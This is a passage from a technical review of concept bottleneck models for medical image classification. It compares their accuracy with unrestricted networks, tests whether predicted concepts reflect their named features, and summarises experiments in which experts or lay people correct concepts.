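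An earlier study of the same CT collection found no loss of accuracy. In *Integration of Radiomics and Tumor Biomarkers in Interpretable Machine Learning Models*, Brocki and Chung (2023) classified 854 nodules with 89.7% accuracy, against 89.1% for an end-to-end network, a difference of about five nodules. Their classifier combined predicted concepts with radiomics, which are measurements such as volume and texture that software calculates inside an outline of the tumour. Radiologists had drawn the outlines, and the end-to-end network didn't get them. The 89.7% came from a nonlinear classifier that is hard to interpret, although a sparse linear one with 12 features was nearly as accurate (89.6%).

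Both lung studies make the task easier for a concept model than clinical practice would. The "diagnosis" is the radiologists' own rating of how malignant a nodule looks, and the same radiologists rated the concepts, so the label may largely restate the concepts, as with the knee grades. Both teams also left out nodules with middling ratings, which are the ones for which a doctor would most want help. Ali and colleagues excluded 1,558 of 2,664 nodules for this reason.

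The largest gain for concepts comes from chest X-rays, but it is also the hardest to trust. In *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) trained a concept bottleneck model (CBM) called XpertXAI to sort X-rays into five diseases and "healthy". On 3,590 test images it had an F1 score of 0.866, against 0.740 for InceptionV3, an image network from 2015. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive calls that are right) and recall (the share of true cases found). It can't exceed the ordinary average of the two, even when all three figures are averaged over the classes in the same way. InceptionV3's reported precision of 0.555 and recall of 0.731 would therefore limit its F1 to 0.643, well below the reported 0.740. XpertXAI's F1 is also slightly above its limit. Either the paper mixes different kinds of average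 or some figures are wrong.

The choice of label predictor mattered more in that study than whether the model used concepts. The best version of XpertXAI used a decision tree. With a small neural network instead, its F1 was 0.688, lower than InceptionV3's.

Skin images show the clearest losses. *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (Yang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) reports average accuracy over five ordinary skin datasets of 78.1% for its concept model, KnoBo, and 84.3% for a fine-tuned vision transformer. *Overcoming Interpretability and Accuracy Trade-off in Medical Imaging* (Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou, 2023) reports that a standard CBM scored 3.5 points below an unrestricted network on skin diseases (79.9% against 83.4%) and 2.1 points below it on a tumour dataset (49.0% against 51.1%). The paper then adds a second predictor that learns the diagnosis directly during training, while the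 final diagnosis still comes from the concepts. This raised accuracy to just above the unrestricted network's on the skin images and 2.3 points above it on the tumours. Leakage may account for some of this gain, since training the second predictor favours shared features that contain information about the diagnosis.

In the table, the gap is the concept model's score minus that of the unrestricted network, in percentage points.

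| Study and images | Cases | Measure | Concept model | Unrestricted network | Gap | Label from concepts alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues, lung CT | 162 nodules | AUROC | 94.4 | 95.3 | −0.9 | Yes (concept-only variant) |
| Brocki and Chung, lung CT | 854 nodules | Accuracy | 89.7 | 89.1 | +0.6 | No, also radiomics |
| Rafferty and colleagues, chest X-ray | 3,590 images | F1 | 86.6 | 74.0 | +12.6 (doubtful) | Yes |
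| Harmanani and colleagues, breast ultrasound, strict bottleneck | 1,875 images | AUROC | 91.8 | 93.5 | −1.7 | Yes |
| The same, MedCBR | 1,875 images | AUROC | 94.2 | 93.5 | +0.7 | No |
| Harmanani and colleagues, mammograms, strict bottleneck | 10,239 images | AUROC | 81.8 | 82.4 | −0.6 | Yes |
| The same, MedCBR | 10,239 images | AUROC | 84.0 | 82.4 | +1.6 | No |
| Yang and colleagues, chest X-ray | 5 datasets | Accuracy | 73.1 | 73.8 | −0.7 | Yes |
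| Yang and colleagues, skin | 5 datasets | Accuracy | 78.1 | 84.3 | −6.2 | Yes |

"Yes" in the last column describes only how the model is wired and does not rule out leakage.

### Is there a trade-off?

Excluding the doubtful chest X-ray result, every model in the table that predicts from concepts alone scored 0.6 to 6.2 points below the best unrestricted network. The models that scored higher than that network also used other information. These comparisons therefore don't support the claim that strict bottlenecks lose no accuracy. Some papers make a similar claim without testing it. Zhao and colleagues say that their graph model mitigates the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but they compare it only with other concept models. On their 254 breast ultrasound images, a plain CBM was more accurate than the graph model (74.9% against 72.8%), though its AUROC was much lower.

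The opposite claim, that a loss is unavoidable, is also too strong. Brocki and Chung call the trade-off inherent in machine learning, yet in the same paper their readable model matches the black box. Most of the losses in the table are under two points and could be due to chance, and there is no loss on the knee X-rays. The loss in accuracy seems to depend on whether experts' concepts determine the label and how well the network can recognise them. However, most of the evidence comes from choices between benign and malignant. Dermatologists and radiologists often have to choose among dozens of diseases, which is closer to the bird task, where bottlenecks lost much more accuracy.

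The baselines are also ageing. Harmanani and colleagues tested three general or medical vision-language models on their breast images, giving each the picture and the BI-RADS guideline. The models found only 30% to 35% of the cancers on ultrasound, compared with 82.5% for MedCBR. But these were small open models with 4 to 11 billion parameters, and unlike MedCBR, they had not been trained on the dataset. There seem to be no comparisons between strict bottlenecks and the much stronger commercial models of 2026 on the same medical images, so choosing a concept model could now sacrifice more accuracy than the table suggests.

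### Images from elsewhere

A model that is a point less accurate at the hospital where it was trained could still be the better choice if it stays accurate elsewhere. An experiment by Koh and colleagues gives some reason to expect this of models that predict through concepts. They trained models on images with each bird species pasted onto its own type of background, such as a forest path, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The unrestricted network had an error rate of 62.7% in identifying species, compared with 48.2% for the joint CBM. Many species share an attribute such as wing colour, so each attribute appeared against many backgrounds in training, which made the CBM less likely to associate the two. Koh and colleagues warn that another set of concepts or another kind of change might not give the same advantage.

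Yang and colleagues applied the idea to medicine with KnoBo, which takes its concepts from medical literature. A language model searches PubMed articles and proposes 150 questions such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?". Another language model reads the reports attached to a large collection of X-rays and marks which findings appear in each one, and a simple classifier learns to recognise each finding from the image. A linear label predictor combines the results. A penalty during training pushes each of its weights towards +1 or −1, depending on whether a language model classed the finding as evidence for or against the disease.

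KnoBo was tested on data with false clues built in. For example, the diseased images in training might all come from men and the healthy ones from women, with the sexes swapped in the test. Other tests used age, race, body position, skin colour or hospital as the false clue. The table gives average accuracy. Guessing would score 50% on the false-clue tests because the classes were balanced.

| Images and model | Same clue as in training | Clue reversed | Ordinary data |
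|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays: fine-tuned transformer | 96.7% | 17.0% | 70.2% |
| X-rays: trained on concept data, no bottleneck | 86.9% | 55.1% | 67.0% |
| X-rays: KnoBo | 89.7% | 58.8% | 73.1% |
| Skin: fine-tuned transformer | 95.6% | 47.6% | 84.3% |
| Skin: trained on concept data, no bottleneck | 88.9% | 59.1% | 77.2% |
| Skin: KnoBo | 86.0% | 70.5% | 78.1% |

The false clues reduced KnoBo's accuracy much less than the transformer's, but they still had an effect. On X-rays with the clue reversed, KnoBo did only a little better than guessing on average, and when the clue was age it scored 38.8%, which means it had learned the clue too. The bottleneck also accounts for only part of the improvement. A network trained on the same concept data but without a bottleneck achieved 38 of the 42 points that KnoBo gained on X-rays, and half of the gain on skin images. On ordinary data, though, that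 network was less accurate than KnoBo.

The medical literature contributed less than the paper's title suggests. When the language model proposed concepts without using any documents, the overall score, which averages the false-clue and ordinary tests, fell from 73.7% to 72.9% on X-rays and from 78.2% to 77.7% on skin images. Removing the penalty on the weights lowered the score by 2.0 points on X-rays and 0.1 on skin images.

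These tests are deliberately extreme, since few hospitals would train on data in which every diseased patient is male. In a more realistic test, Ali and colleagues applied their finished lung model to 536 nodules from a different collection, and AUROC dropped from 94.4% to 78.7%. The model found 87% of the malignant nodules in the original collection but only 64% of those in the new one. Training on concepts did not prevent the drop. It is unknown whether it made the drop smaller, because the researchers did not test the concept-only variant or an unrestricted network on the new nodules.

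*Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025) notes that another attempt to align bottlenecks with clinical knowledge needed extra labels marking which concepts should count. It adds that concept shift, in which concept values become unreliable on unfamiliar images, remains a concern. *AnyBottle* (2026) trains a compact bottleneck to imitate an existing black box, and warns that if the black box relies on a shortcut, a faithful copy may reproduce the shortcut instead of exposing it.

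### The price of concept labels

Besides any loss of accuracy, predicting through concepts requires someone to supply the concepts. For the ultrasound images, a radiologist marked 15 findings on every lesion in a collection of 1,875 images, which comes to roughly 28,000 judgements if each image shows one lesion. Harmanani and colleagues name this dependence on expert labels as a limitation of their method.

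Written reports can greatly reduce the work of labelling concepts. Rafferty and colleagues needed about 20 minutes of a radiologist's time to list the concepts for their six categories. Software then searched nearly 36,000 reports for the corresponding phrases, skipping findings mentioned only as absent. But this can inflate benchmark accuracy, because the disease labels in that X-ray collection also come from the reports, so the concepts and labels are partly two readings of the same text.

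Cheap labels may reduce accuracy where no reports exist. Yang and colleagues had 377,110 X-rays with real reports, and KnoBo came within 0.7 points of the best unrestricted network on ordinary X-rays. For skin images, they had to use GPT-4V-generated captions for 56,590 images, and the gap was 6.2 points. They attribute the weaker result to the lack of large-scale data for learning the concepts. The label-free CBM that Harmanani and colleagues tested on ultrasound reached an AUROC of only 60.0%, where 50% is chance.

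Expert labels can be worthwhile when patients are scarcer than annotators' time. On the knee X-rays, the sequential CBM of Koh and colleagues matched the unrestricted network with only about a quarter of the training data, but each training X-ray needed ten extra grades from a radiologist. There was no comparable saving in training data on the bird images.

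## Tests of whether the concepts mean what their names say

A model can reach the right diagnosis with concept values that have little to do with their names, so accuracy benchmarks can't show that a value labelled "spiculation" measures spiculation. If it does, it should be high when a radiologist sees fine lines radiating from the mass and low when she doesn't. It should depend on the edge of the mass, where the lines are. It should also change when someone adds or removes the lines, and stay the same when only something unrelated changes. Researchers have tested for all of these properties, mostly using photographs of birds.

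### Agreement with expert labels

The basic measure is how well the predicted concepts match the experts' labels, which Koh and colleagues call concept accuracy. It overstates how well a detector identifies rare findings. If 5% of masses are spiculated, a detector that always outputs "absent" is right 95% of the time. AUROC avoids this problem, but neither measure can show that a detector relies on a related finding. If spiculation and an irregular margin are both present or both absent in 90% of masses, a detector that responds only to the margin will be 90% accurate for spiculation.

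The score also depends on how finely the list divides the findings. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2024), in *Transparent and Clinically Interpretable AI for Lung Cancer Detection in Chest X-Rays*, started with 28 phrases that a radiologist had picked from reports. The model's top-scoring concept was correct for 27.3% of X-rays. After the radiologist merged the phrases into six groups, the figure rose to 97.1%. Merging removed near-duplicates such as "nodular opacity" and "nodular opacities", which no network could tell apart in an image. But merging also made the test easier. Half the X-rays were healthy, and one of the six groups was "unremarkable", so a network that could only tell healthy lungs from cancerous ones would get about half the concepts right.

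Even with the 28 poorly predicted concepts, the best version of the model diagnosed cancer almost as well as an ordinary network (F1 of 0.757 against 0.780).

### Which part of the image matters

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) gave an early warning that concepts may not mean what their names say in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* They used heat maps to trace concept values in bird models back to the pixels. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and none of the three methods they tried for "leg color" highlighted the leg. This happened in both the jointly trained and the independently trained model, on images where both had predicted the concept correctly.

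They also trained knee models with a single concept in the bottleneck. The jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50 of a grade, while a predictor given the radiologists' true value for the same concept had errors of 0.59 to 0.80. This difference suggests leakage.

Heat maps are weak evidence on their own because some do badly in tests of faithfulness, and Margeloiu and colleagues conceded that existing methods may be unsuited to concept models. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) used a more direct test in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* They blacked out the part of the image a concept refers to and measured how far the predicted value moved on a scale from 0 to 1, then repeated this with a part belonging to another concept. A good detector's prediction should change a lot in the first case and hardly at all in the second.

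| Images | Model | Named part hidden | Unrelated part hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Standard CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds | Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Birds | Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Birds | Probabilistic CBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| Everyday scenes | Standard CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Everyday scenes | Concept embedding model | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Everyday scenes | Probabilistic CBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |

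On the bird images, hiding the named part made almost no more difference than hiding another part. A model could still report the colour of a hidden tail, apparently by inferring it from the head and body. The newer models, concept embedding models and the related probabilistic CBM, which gives each concept's vector a random spread, produce concept values that barely change, even when the part they are supposed to describe is removed. The bird results therefore give little support to Raman and colleagues' hopes for these designs.

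The test suits only concepts with a definite location in the image, such as spiculation. Radiologists judge whether a heart is enlarged by comparing its width with that of the chest, so a detector of enlarged hearts should respond to more than the heart.

### Changing one thing at a time

Related features occur together in photographs, so a network can learn to use one as a stand-in for another. Raman and colleagues removed this correlation by drawing simple pictures in which each position held a triangle or a square, chosen independently of the others. All the networks learned to identify every shape perfectly. The researchers then searched for changes to the rest of the picture that would alter the prediction for the shape at one position. These changes moved the predicted value by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in the deepest networks. Standard remedies, such as training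 on deliberately disturbed images, did not bring the shift below 0.6 without reducing accuracy.

These disturbances come from a deliberate search, and no scanner would produce them by accident, so this test is a worst case. The newer models did somewhat better on it, scoring 0.72 for the concept embedding model and 0.64 for the probabilistic CBM, against 1.0 for a standard CBM (lower is better). But hiding an unrelated shape with a black patch moved their values by 0.36 and 0.33, compared with 0.05 for the standard model.

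Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025), in *SUB*, made the opposite change, altering the concept and leaving the rest of the bird as it was. Image generators tend to draw an ordinary blue jay when asked for one with a yellow crown, so the researchers generated two pictures together, one of a blue jay and one of some bird with a yellow crown. In the early steps they averaged the two pictures wherever they were similar, which gave the jay the yellow crown, and then let the pictures separate. Software selected the best 50 of 500 images for each combination of species and attribute, and people checked samples. The final set contains 38,400 images covering 768 combinations.

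A CBM shown a blue jay with a yellow crown returned exactly the same concepts as for a normal blue jay, including "blue crown". Bader and colleagues conclude that the models infer the concepts from the species. Models trained with separate labels for each image also failed, as did leading vision-language models.

If medical models work like this, a network could recognise melanoma from its overall appearance and then list the features that melanomas usually have. The list would be right for typical cases and wrong for unusual ones, which are the cases where a dermatologist has most reason to read it.

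SUB doesn't show the same individual bird before and after the change. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) fills this gap with a set of images made by editing one attribute of a single bird.

Some newer designs try to tie each concept to a region of the image. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) derives each concept from the regions most relevant to it. Kazmierczak et al. (2026), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that CLIP often wrongly predicts whether a concept is present, and propose a method for locating the pixels that correspond to each concept. Even in the right location, a detector could measure the wrong feature, such as the brightness of a mass's edge instead of the lines radiating from it.

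### Benchmarks with known concepts

With real images, researchers rarely know the true rule that connects concepts to labels, so they can't tell whether a failure comes from the model or the data. *Measuring What Matters* avoids this problem by generating the data. Its main task is to sort cartoon robots into two types, Glorps and Drents. Each robot has nine body parts with two options each, such as a square or round head, and some options come in several visible subtypes. This gives 7,680 different robots, and the researchers chose a formula that sets the probability that each is a Glorp. They can then hide, blur or mislabel any part and see what fails.

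In the main experiment, the training images included only six of the ten foot types, while the test images included all ten. One version of the model used the seven concepts in the true rule, and another used twelve that an annotator might list after looking at the training images, with the six foot types they show in place of "pointed or flat". The benchmark measures accuracy before and after replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones, and compares it with that of a black box, which scored 88%.

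With the right list, a standard CBM scored 84.5%, and 92.0% when every concept was replaced by its true value. With the annotator's list, it scored 77.6% and 85.7%, so it stayed below the black box even when every listed concept was correct. This is because none of the six foot concepts applied to the unfamiliar feet, which left no way to record whether they were pointed.

Other architectures receive extra information from the image, so they might have recovered the missing concept. They failed for different reasons:

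- In the concept embedding model, the vectors did contain the missing foot shape, and a separate classifier trained on them could read it with 99% accuracy. But the vectors encoded it differently for familiar and unfamiliar feet, so a label predictor trained on the familiar ones couldn't use it.
- The probabilistic CBM stores one vector for "present" and another for "absent". When it couldn't recognise a concept, the two were nearly identical, and entering the right answer made little difference.
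- The energy-based model uses one encoding of the image for both concepts and label. Training it on the incomplete list damaged that encoding, and it was 8 points more accurate without the concept terms in its loss.

The researchers also had CLIP label the twelve concepts automatically. The resulting label-free CBM was 71.9% accurate, but replacing all its concept values with the true ones lowered accuracy to 53.6%. If the model's values had represented the named concepts, this replacement should have raised accuracy. Rounding the model's own values to 0 or 1 lowered accuracy by a similar amount, which suggests leakage.

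A second task shows how small concept errors add up. The model checks a Sudoku board using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and the board is valid only if all 27 are satisfied. Blurring the images lowered each detector's accuracy by only a few percentage points but raised the share of boards with at least one wrong concept from a quarter to more than half. If errors are independent and occur at rate ε, that share is 1 − (1 − ε)²⁷, which is 24% when ε is 1% and 56% when ε is 3%. A clinician reading a list of 27 findings with an average accuracy of 97% would therefore see at least one mistake more than half the time.

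The robot and Sudoku benchmarks are meant for diagnosing faults in models. Robots and Sudoku boards are much simpler than tissue, so the results should carry over to a medical task only where the same mechanism is present, such as a finding missing from the list of concepts.

### Concepts labelled by vision-language models

Automatic labels are attractive because expert labels are expensive. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on images that already had reference labels. Every model used the same list of concepts to keep the comparison fair. Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026) published a revised version in the journal *Machine Learning*, but the figures below are from the 2025 preprint.

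The quality of the automatic labels varied widely. On birds, Grounding DINO, a model that finds described objects in images, had 97% precision and 90% recall, while CLIP had 53% precision and 58% recall. On celebrities' faces, the best model had 69% precision and 67% recall. On computer-generated shapes, CLIP had the highest precision, at only 32%, even though the concepts were as simple as colour and form. Debole and colleagues suspect that these images differ too much from the models' training data.

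Poor concepts often did no visible harm to the final prediction:

| Images | Source of concept labels | F1 for the label | AUROC for the concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Reference labels (standard CBM) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Shapes | CLIP (label-free CBM) | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| Faces | Reference labels (standard CBM) | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Faces | CLIP (label-free CBM) | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| Birds | Reference labels (standard CBM) | 0.69 | 0.91 |
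| Birds | CLIP (label-free CBM) | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Birds | Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 0.60 | 0.79 |

On faces, the label-free CBM was the most accurate model at telling men from women, yet its concepts did worse than random guessing, with values far below the 0.5 that random scores would average. Such low values are odd. Either the concept scores tended to run opposite to the labels or something in the calculation was unusual, so the ranking is safer to rely on than the exact numbers. Still, accuracy gave almost no indication here of which models had meaningful concepts, which matters to anyone choosing a model by its accuracy.

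Debole and colleagues left out larger vision-language models because of their cost, and those available in late 2026 would probably label images better. A few expert labels may also help a lot. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) combine automatic and expert labels in a model called VH-CBM, and report more accurate concepts than with automatic labels alone, even when experts label only 1% of the images.

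### Two audits on medical images

Post-hoc CBMs and TCAV represent a concept as a direction in a trained network's internal numbers. Nicolson's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, shows how such directions can mislead. In a made-up dataset where red objects were often triangles, the directions for "red" and "triangle" became similar, and TCAV indicated that a network relied on redness to recognise striped triangles. But the network had classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test correctly, whatever their colour, so it probably wasn't using redness.

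Nicolson then examined a melanoma classifier with an AUROC of 0.91, using features that dermatologists had labelled, such as regular and irregular streaks. A direction is only useful if it separates images with the feature from images without it. When the comparison images were chosen at random, as is usual, the directions were 50% to 65% accurate, where 50% is guessing. Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% when the comparison images were known to lack the feature. For rulers, dark corners and dark borders, which have nothing to do with the disease, accuracy was 80% to 90%.

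Among the better directions, those for "regular vascular structures" and "irregular vascular structures" should have differed, but each was more similar to the other than to almost any other direction. Nicolson attributes this to training both against the same images without visible vessels, so that each partly represented "vessels are present". The resulting TCAV scores looked sensible, with irregular features counting towards melanoma, and a dermatologist would probably have accepted them. Nicolson concluded that the scores could not be interpreted, because the directions did not seem to represent the named features.

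Rafferty and colleagues asked one radiologist with more than ten years' experience to judge the explanations of XpertXAI, their concept model for chest X-rays. The radiologist scored explanations for 60 X-rays, 40 with lung cancer and 20 healthy, from 0 (clinically irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). Heat maps from LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM mostly scored 0 and often highlighted clear lung or areas outside the lungs. XpertXAI's explanations scored 3 on every healthy X-ray and most of the cancerous ones. The radiologist's only complaint was that XpertXAI sometimes confused masses with nodules.

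The heat maps also matched poorly with boxes that radiologists had drawn around abnormalities on 921 other X-rays. XpertXAI was not tested this way because its explanations are words. The comparison is therefore uneven, since the word "mass" can be rated fully correct without any evidence that the network responded to the mass. XpertXAI also displays only the two concepts with the highest scores, which aren't necessarily the ones that decided the diagnosis. Only one radiologist, apparently the one who had chosen the concepts, judged the explanations. The audit shows that XpertXAI usually names findings a radiologist considers relevant. This tests whether the explanations are plausible and the concepts accurate, but not what drives the concept values.

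### When the labels are wrong, or the experts disagree

All these tests need correct labels. *Measuring What Matters* reviewed 123 papers on concept models and found that 72 used the CUB bird photographs, whose labels are faulty. Annotators made mistakes and marked some attributes as not visible. Koh and colleagues' majority vote then gave every bird of a species the same attributes, including any that its photograph doesn't show.

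If the test labels come from the same vote, a detector that infers wing colour from the species gets a perfect score, and one that correctly responds only to visible wings scores lower. Such labels probably explain part of what Margeloiu and Raman found, since their bird models had been trained to report what is typical of a species. They can't be the whole explanation, because Bader and colleagues saw the same failure in models trained on labels for individual images.

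The knee X-rays are better in this respect because radiologists graded each one separately. Labels taken from written reports have a different weakness. XpertXAI's training data treat a finding as absent if the report doesn't mention it, but a radiologist may leave out a finding that seems unimportant to the question at hand.

When experts disagree, even a perfect detector can't match all their labels. Suppose each radiologist is right about spiculation 90% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the others. Two of them will agree in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. A perfect detector will score 90% against one radiologist's labels, so a detector that scores 95% has learned something about that radiologist's habits or the cues that lead to her mistakes. Against the majority vote of three radiologists, a perfect detector will score 97.2%, because the vote is right that often.

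This calculation assumes that the question put to the radiologists has a correct answer. For a concept such as "irregular", there may be no correct answer, only differing opinions. In that case, the share of experts who would use the word is a better target than a yes or no. *Measuring What Matters* lists four skin and chest datasets and classes the concepts in all of them as subjective, and reader studies have measured such disagreement among dermatologists.

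Subjective concepts may also be less useful to the people who read them. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) asked members of the public to spot fraudulent emails using concepts such as "time pressure", whose presence is partly a matter of opinion. People who saw the concepts were right 83% of the time, compared with 81% for people who saw only the model's verdict, and the difference was not significant. Bogani and colleagues conclude from this study and a second one about birds that concepts help when people can easily identify them, find the task difficult and actively work with the model. The two tasks also differed in familiarity, so the studies can't show how much of the effect was due to subjectivity.

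## Experiments in which people correct the concepts

In most experiments on correcting concepts, software rather than a doctor enters the correction, using the label an expert gave the image. These experiments measure how well the model responds to a correct value, but not whether a doctor would have entered one.

### Corrections from a perfect expert

On knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues corrected the concepts in a fixed order, starting with the one whose correction had helped most on a separate set of images. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. That is a large gain for this task, where the errors of the concept models and the unrestricted network had differed by only about 0.02.

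With all ten concepts corrected, the independently trained model was the most accurate, although it had been slightly worse than the other two before any corrections. Its label predictor had been trained on experts' values, which are also what the corrections supply. Corrections helped less when a linear label predictor replaced the three-layer one, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why. This is a drawback for hospitals, because the linear predictor is the one whose weights they can read.

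For the birds, one answer about wing colour set all the wing-colour attributes at once. The questions about each group of attributes came in random order, and accuracy improved substantially only after several answers. Corrections did not help the jointly trained model, which was the most accurate bottleneck model without them. They worked better when its label predictor received probabilities instead of logits, but that version made more errors before any corrections.

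The simulated expert never tires or makes a mistake, and its corrections can include information that a person looking at the image might not have. The bird corrections came from the majority vote for each species, so they revealed information about the species that the model had to predict. For people whose knees never reached grade 2 on the standard scale, radiologists did not assess most of the concepts, and the researchers filled in zeros. Some of the "true" knee values therefore come from the grade that the model has to predict, which probably makes corrections look more useful than a radiologist's would be.

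Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic. They see the knee results as a hint that a radiologist working with the model could outperform either alone, but say more careful human studies are needed to show this.

Human error matters most when the model already predicts concepts accurately. The bird models got about 3.4% of their concepts wrong. If a person who is right 90% of the time replaced every predicted value, the error rate would rise to 10%.

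### Choosing what to ask

A busy doctor will not check every concept, so some researchers have the software choose which ones the doctor should check. In *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), a policy picks the next concept based on the person's earlier answers, the model's predictions and the cost of each question. Developers can add such a policy to a model they have already trained.

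The invented mammogram model from earlier, which gave one patient a cancer probability of 0.66, shows why the choice matters. A simple policy is to ask about the concept whose answer would change that probability most on average. The last column shows this average change, weighting each of the two possible answers by the probability the model assigns to it.

| Concept | Predicted value | Cancer probability if present | Cancer probability if absent | Average change |
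|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular margin | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 6 points |
| Spiculation | 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 15 points |
| Benign calcification | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 8 points |

The policy would select spiculation first. But if checking for spiculation required a magnified view and took three times as long as checking for benign calcification, it would be better to start with calcification, which would yield 8 points per unit of time compared with 5 for spiculation. The calculation relies on the model estimating its own uncertainty accurately. If the model is confident but wrong about a finding, this policy may never select that finding for checking.

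*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) compares several ways of choosing which concepts to correct and estimates how long each takes. With one of them, n corrections take on the order of τ_g + 3τ_f + nτ_i, where τ_g and τ_f are the times to run the concept and label predictors and τ_i is the time an expert needs to correct one concept. The expert's time will usually make up most of the total, since the software runs in a fraction of a second. The paper also distinguishes between making the same number of corrections in every case and setting one total for a batch of cases. With a shared total, a radiologist could skip the obvious images and spend longer on the doubtful ones.

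### Handing over to someone who makes mistakes

Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, drop the assumption that the expert is always right. Their model has an extra option for each concept and for the final label, which is to hand the question to a person. During training, a wrong answer costs 1, whether the model or the person gives it, and handing over costs an additional λ. The model should therefore hand over when

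P(model wrong) > P(person wrong) + λ.

Suppose the model has a 20% chance of being wrong about spiculation and the radiologist has a 10% chance. With λ = 0.05, the radiologist should judge spiculation, because 0.20 is greater than 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. With λ = 0.15, the model's prediction should stand, because 0.20 is less than 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25.

One test used small photographs of animals and vehicles, with 16 concepts that could not distinguish a deer from a cat. When there was no penalty for handing decisions to a simulated person, a model that could hand over both concepts and labels reached 98.4% accuracy while still predicting about 82% of the labels itself. A model that could hand over only concepts reached 90.7%, even though the simulated person got every concept right.

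On the bird photographs, Pugnana and colleagues simulated people whose mistakes about the concepts were based on how unsure the original annotators had been. Handing concepts over to these simulated people brought no overall advantage, but it could still help with individual images. For a photograph of a Nelson's sharp-tailed sparrow, the model handed over five of its 112 concepts, including some for parts hidden by grass or turned away from the camera, and the answers changed its prediction from the wrong species to the right one.

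Training the method requires a record of the person's own answers, which a hospital would have to collect. The method also assigns the same cost to checking one finding as to making the whole diagnosis, although Pugnana and colleagues expect checking a finding to be easier.

### Corrections on degraded images

Doctors have good reason to correct a model when an image is poor but still readable. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found that corrections can be much less effective on such images if the label predictor also receives information that bypasses the concepts.

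One experiment used models trained on bird photographs with a quarter of the usual concepts. A standard CBM identified the species correctly in 56.5% of images, and a concept embedding model, which also uses information beyond the concepts, did so in 74.4%. Adding random black and white specks to 5% of the pixels cut the concept embedding model's accuracy to 24.1%. Correcting concepts helped, but even with every concept corrected, the model was still much less accurate than on clean images. After the same corrections, the standard CBM was equally accurate on clean and noisy images.

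Once a person has corrected every concept in a standard CBM, nothing from the noisy image reaches the label predictor. In a concept embedding model, however, the label predictor still receives vectors that the network computed from the noisy image. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. They propose, as a minimum standard, that a corrected model should predict at least as well as the best classifier that uses only the corrected concepts.

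MixCEM represents each concept with two fixed vectors, which are the same for all images, plus a part that depends on the image. This part is multiplied by 1 − H(p), where H(p) is the entropy, in bits, of the concept's predicted probability. The multiplier is 0.71 at a probability of 0.95 and zero at 0.5, so the model relies more on the fixed vectors when a concept is uncertain. In its developers' experiments, MixCEM matched the concept embedding model on clean bird photographs and responded much better to corrections on noisy ones. However, it did not always recover its full accuracy when the concept list was incomplete.

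This works because noise makes the model less certain about its concepts. Images from an unfamiliar scanner might instead make it confidently wrong, and MixCEM would then let the misleading information through. None of the main test tasks were medical.

### Lay people, emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues replaced the simulated expert with 705 members of the public, recruited online in the UK. In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people decided whether a photograph showed a Le Conte's or a Savannah sparrow. Everyone judged ten items without learning whether their answers were right, and the five most accurate people in each group won £5.

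Each participant worked with one of four levels of support. Some had no help, and some saw only the model's verdict. Others also saw six concepts, shown as blue boxes if the model had detected them and grey if not. The last group could also click a box to change a concept and see whether the verdict changed. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right about eight of every ten.

| Support | Emails judged correctly | Sparrows judged correctly |
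|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Verdict only | 81% | 79% |
| Verdict and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Verdict and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

For emails, all three kinds of support were significantly better than none, but they did not differ significantly from one another. For sparrows, both groups that saw concepts beat the unaided group, but neither was significantly better than the group that saw only the verdict. The verdict alone did not help significantly. Comparing the concept groups with the verdict-only group isolates the value of the concepts, and the observed gain was 2 to 4 points in both studies.

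The averages don't show how people did on the emails the model got wrong. On those emails, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the verdict. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.047), but it is the result advocates of concept models hope for, since it means the concepts helped people notice the model's mistakes. The group that could change the concepts, however, showed no significant benefit.

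The sparrow study did not repeat this result. On the birds that the model got wrong, no differences between groups were significant, and the estimates suggest that support made people less accurate. The published averages, which are rounded, imply that unaided people got roughly 69% of these birds right, against about 55% with the verdict, 50% with fixed concepts and 60% with concepts they could change. Concepts clearly helped only on the birds that the model got right, where accuracy rose from 74% unaided to about 90%.

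In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow data, people who saw fixed concepts seemed less willing to follow a correct verdict when more of the concepts were wrong. The effect was small and uncertain, and it did not appear among people who could change the concepts.

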